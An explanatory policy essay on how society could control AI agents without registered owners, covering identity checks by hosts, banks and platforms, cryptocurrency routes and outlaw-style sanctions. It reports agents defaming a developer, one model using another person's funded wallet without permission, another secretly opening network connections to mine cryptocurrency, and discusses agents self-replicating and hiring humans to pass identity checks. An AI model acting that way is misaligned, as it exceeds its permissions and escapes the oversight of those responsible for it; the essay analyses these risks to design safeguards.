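Careless operators already exist. The person behind MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, this operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did, which goes beyond carelessness. But the agent relied on GitHub and commercial models, and if those companies had demanded an identifier, the operator would have had to register the agent or give up the experiment.

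Criminal use is documented too. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent built to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* explains that the agent searched for AI models left exposed online, including self-hosted ones, and used them without paying. This hid the criminals and kept model providers from banning them. The agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Symantec captured the instructions with a decoy that didn't run the attackers' tools. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec's report doesn't give the number of victims.

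A criminal who downloads a model doesn't need to hijack one and has no account for a provider to close. Punishing the model's developer may not be an option either. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, not developers of lawful models that criminals later changed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026).

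Some operators work from countries that won't help investigators. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) describes twelve waves of attacks on Taiwan's government systems in July, in which agents compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel files. The attackers used free software, including OpenClaw. Investigators suspect links to China, but Taiwan's government has not named a culprit. The North Korean group Kimsuky runs models on its own computers, so no provider can read the instructions it gives them. A foreign registrar could do little to either group except publish a warning.

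Agents with no human principal are still mostly a forecast. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of independence. At the first, a person pays the agent's bills and can stop it by closing its accounts. At the second, the agent earns enough to pay its own bills but depends on one host. At the third, it can copy itself to new hosts faster than anyone can shut the copies down. At the fourth, it also changes its own methods when platforms change their rules. When they wrote in April 2026, no agent had reached the fourth level.

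Some of what an agent would need to operate without a traceable owner already exists. Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw* reports that in February 2026 an agent called Molty21 used bitcoin to rent a server and buy AI credits, then set up a second agent. Its owner was easy to find because he announced this himself. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a prototype whose builder permanently gave up the power to change the rules that govern the agent's record on a public blockchain. Anyone can verify that a recorded action came from the agent's key, but the record doesn't identify a human operator.

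Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, argues in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy always begins with something a human gives it, such as a task or a password. If he is right, most agents without a principal will once have had owners who died, lost interest or went into hiding. Qu and colleagues would keep the people who helped launch such an agent liable, especially if they left out required safeguards, but this helps a victim only if those people can be found.

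### What an unregistered agent still needs

Even an agent with no owner has to run somewhere, and most need other services too. Each supplier could check who is asking:

| What the agent needs | Possible check | Main cost | General way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Identify customers before renting them a server | Slower sign-ups and more personal documents to protect | A host that doesn't ask, or the operator's own computer |
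| Computing power and a model | Require a valid registration for each account | Honest users lose access if the register makes a mistake | A downloaded model, or somebody else's access |
| A bank or payment account | Identify the person responsible and limit spending | Constant monitoring, because agents change | An account in another person's name |
| Platforms | Refuse agents that don't identify themselves | Lost sales to customers who use agents | Posing as a person |
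| Human services | Identify employers and screen the tasks they post | Reviewers' time and some mistaken refusals | Tasks that look harmless on their own |

Hosts have few legal duties to check. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the rule was still a proposal in March 2025, the date of the copy cited here (AGORA, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*).

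A US rule on computing power from November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies and certain others from renting advanced chips that they can't legally import. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the licence requirement applies only above a very high threshold of computing power. A single agent renting an ordinary server would fall far below that threshold.

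Banks already have to identify their customers, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that make payments, points out that the rules assume the customer is human. It discusses making the company that runs the payment infrastructure responsible for identifying every agent on it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) says a payment firm should know who stands behind the agent, what it can do, what it may spend, what evidence links its actions to an instruction, and who can stop it. These checks would have to continue after the account opens, because an operator can swap the agent's model or tools at any time.

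Identity checks seem to work against agents acting alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites tests in which models could rent servers and write self-spreading programs, but failed to complete the whole process of copying themselves. The models had particular trouble with identity checks.

An agent could get past such a check by paying a person to take it. RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets agents hire people for tasks such as collecting a package. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly listed there on 20 February. Software had posted at least 99 of them, but the site labelled the employer "human" for 300 of the 303. The median pay was $25 per worker. Some tasks involved opening accounts or posing as someone else.

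Seven simple screening rules picked out 52 suspicious tasks, with one false alarm. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after classifying the same tasks by hand, so they would probably do worse on new tasks, especially once employers learned to avoid the wording the rules flag. Even so, the marketplace had no comparable screening at the time. It now advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

### How much can the checks achieve?

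Qu and colleagues argue that control by hosts, platforms and governments affects how common self-sufficient agents are, but not whether they exist. To survive, such an agent must earn at least as much as it spends and start new copies faster than others shut the old ones down.

Suppose an agent costs $24 a day to run and earns $40. Whenever a host discovers it and closes its account, it pays $100 for a new one under a false identity. Its daily surplus is $16, so each account has to last at least 6.25 days on average to cover that $100. Hosts could put it out of business by finding it sooner than that on average. If it could hire somebody to open each new account for $25, hosts would have to find it within about a day and a half.

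The same checks hardly affect an agent that makes a lot of money from each crime. One $40,000 fraud would pay for 400 new accounts at $100 each. A spy agency doesn't need its AI agents to make a profit.

Reducing the number of unregistered agents is still worthwhile, because most fraud victims will be targeted by ordinary swindlers rather than spy agencies. But Qu and colleagues warn that a few agents that are hard to shut down could do disproportionate harm, as early computer viruses did. The checks also miss agents that break in instead of asking for a service. The attackers in Taiwan, for example, exploited a flaw in how a login service checked signatures, and the remedy is to fix that flaw.

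### Why cryptocurrency is harder to control

If regulators shut rogue agents out of ordinary finance, the agents might turn to cryptocurrency. Opening a bank account requires a bank's approval, but software can create a cryptocurrency wallet by itself because a wallet needs only a secret key. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu consider this route especially dangerous because cryptocurrencies have no real barrier to entry, no built-in identity checks, little oversight and no way to reverse a payment.

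*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) identifies some places where control is possible. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can identify their customers. Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze those tokens. If a swindler's agent took $40,000 in a stablecoin from a timber merchant, the issuer might be able to freeze the money. If the merchant had paid in bitcoin, a court would generally need the key or the help of an exchange to recover it.

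Many blockchains are also public, so investigators can follow money between wallets even if they don't know who owns the wallets. But some exchanges check very little, and some services exist to hide where money came from. Agents will also need exchanges less as more businesses accept stablecoins directly.

A rich agent may still depend on a model provider. In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced an AI that pays for its own existence, improves itself and copies itself without human help. According to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that such "sovereign" agents run on models from highly centralised companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies could cut the agents off, at least until the agents moved to downloadable models.

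Hadfield and her co-authors suggest that developers train agents to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. They think this is a better starting point than identity checks across the whole economy, which would be burdensome and hard to apply evenly.

The training would have to still work when cryptocurrency is the easiest way to finish a task. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 an OpenAI research model updating a trading app needed tokens to pay fees on a test network, failed to get free ones, and used somebody's funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value. Marino and Juels mention a more surprising case at Alibaba, where an agent in development opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told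 it to.

Neither case tested the proposed training, so neither shows that it would fail. But developers would need to test for this behavior before release, even in agents they never meant to handle cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels recommend such tests, along with spending limits and wallets that require a human's signature as well as the agent's.

Training is a much weaker safeguard in a model that anyone can download, because users can retrain it. A criminal may not need to, since the rule lets a human authorise the payment and the criminal can do that personally. The proposal is therefore useful mainly against agents that exceed their instructions. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers have a better chance of stopping criminals' payments.

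### Can an agent be an outlaw?

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* likens an agent that loses its registration to a medieval outlaw, who lost the protection of the law. Other agents would risk sanctions if they served the unregistered agent, and companies with the most capable models would turn it away. The institution that revoked the registration could also encourage others to seize the agent's assets by promising that they won't be liable. The agent would be left with the informal economy, and might not survive there.

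Agents that refuse service are carrying out an institution's ruling, which an appeal can overturn, so their refusal doesn't bring back the peer punishment that institutions were meant to replace.

Seizure comes much closer to peer punishment. Players in the public goods experiments had to pay to punish, but an agent that may keep what it seizes profits from punishing. It therefore has a reason to hunt for outlaws and to avoid checking carefully whether it has found one. Suppose a registrar outlawed the joinery's purchasing agent while it controlled an account holding $15,000. Whichever agent acted fastest might take all of it before the timber supplier, who is owed $40,000, had filed a claim. If the joinery later won its appeal, someone would have to recover the money.

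The same paper describes a safer model from maritime law. When a ship causes damage and its owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and, if nobody appears to defend it, order its sale to pay the victims. A court could likewise freeze an ownerless agent's account, wait a fixed time for someone to contest the claim, and then use the money to pay the people the agent had harmed. Private firms could still find and report the assets for a fee. The court would need a bank, an exchange or a host to carry out the order, so the agent's cryptocurrency might stay out of reach.

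Outlawry by revocation also has no effect on an agent that never registered, because there is no registration to revoke. To exclude such an agent, businesses would have to refuse every agent without a valid registration. That would treat all unregistered agents as outlaws, even though no institution had found that they did anything wrong.

### Refuse them all, or let them in with limits?

Some companies already refuse agents. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity names Amazon and banks such as JPMorgan Chase, according to Biometric Update. To refuse agents, a website must be able to tell them from people, so people have to prove that they are human.

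The proof is hard to design. Sada says AI can fake identity documents and selfies, and has beaten some live-face checks within 12 months of their introduction. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle for telling people from software, shows at most that a person was there at that moment. Sada's company offers an alternative, World ID, but most of the world's internet users don't have it. By the company's own count, it has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of whom have verified themselves in person.

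Mistakes and delays would mostly affect innocent people. If a shop has a million human visitors a day and its check wrongly rejects 1% of them, it turns away 10,000 people. If the check takes ten seconds, the visitors together spend almost 2,800 hours a day on it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* also warns of a market in which poor people sell their proof of humanity to AI agents. The sellers would lose access to services that require it, and the buyers would pass as human.

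A ban would also end anonymous use of agents. Someone planning to leave a violent partner might want an agent to compare refuges without leaving their name anywhere. A registry could keep their name private in most circumstances, but they would have to trust the registry and everyone who can force it to disclose the name.

Bans may not keep agents out. Cloudflare's Bryan Becker expects that if websites block agents that follow the rules, users will switch to ones that don't. Shops would then get more agents posing as people and fewer that identify themselves as agents.

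The alternative is to let unidentified agents in but limit what they can do. Cloudflare's plan allows for this at its lowest level, and a proposed protocol called MOLE would limit the rate of requests without identifying individual users. A timber merchant could let any agent read its price list and buy a few planks, but ask for identification before giving credit, opening a lasting account or accepting a large order. For riskier services, such as bank accounts, refusing unidentified agents altogether is easier to justify.

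Limits on unregistered agents have to account for how easily someone can create new identities. If a merchant gives every unidentified buyer $200 of credit, a swindler can send 200 agents and take $40,000 of goods. The merchant can prevent this by shipping only after the money has arrived in its own account. Forged bank confirmations then gain the swindler nothing, however many agents send them.
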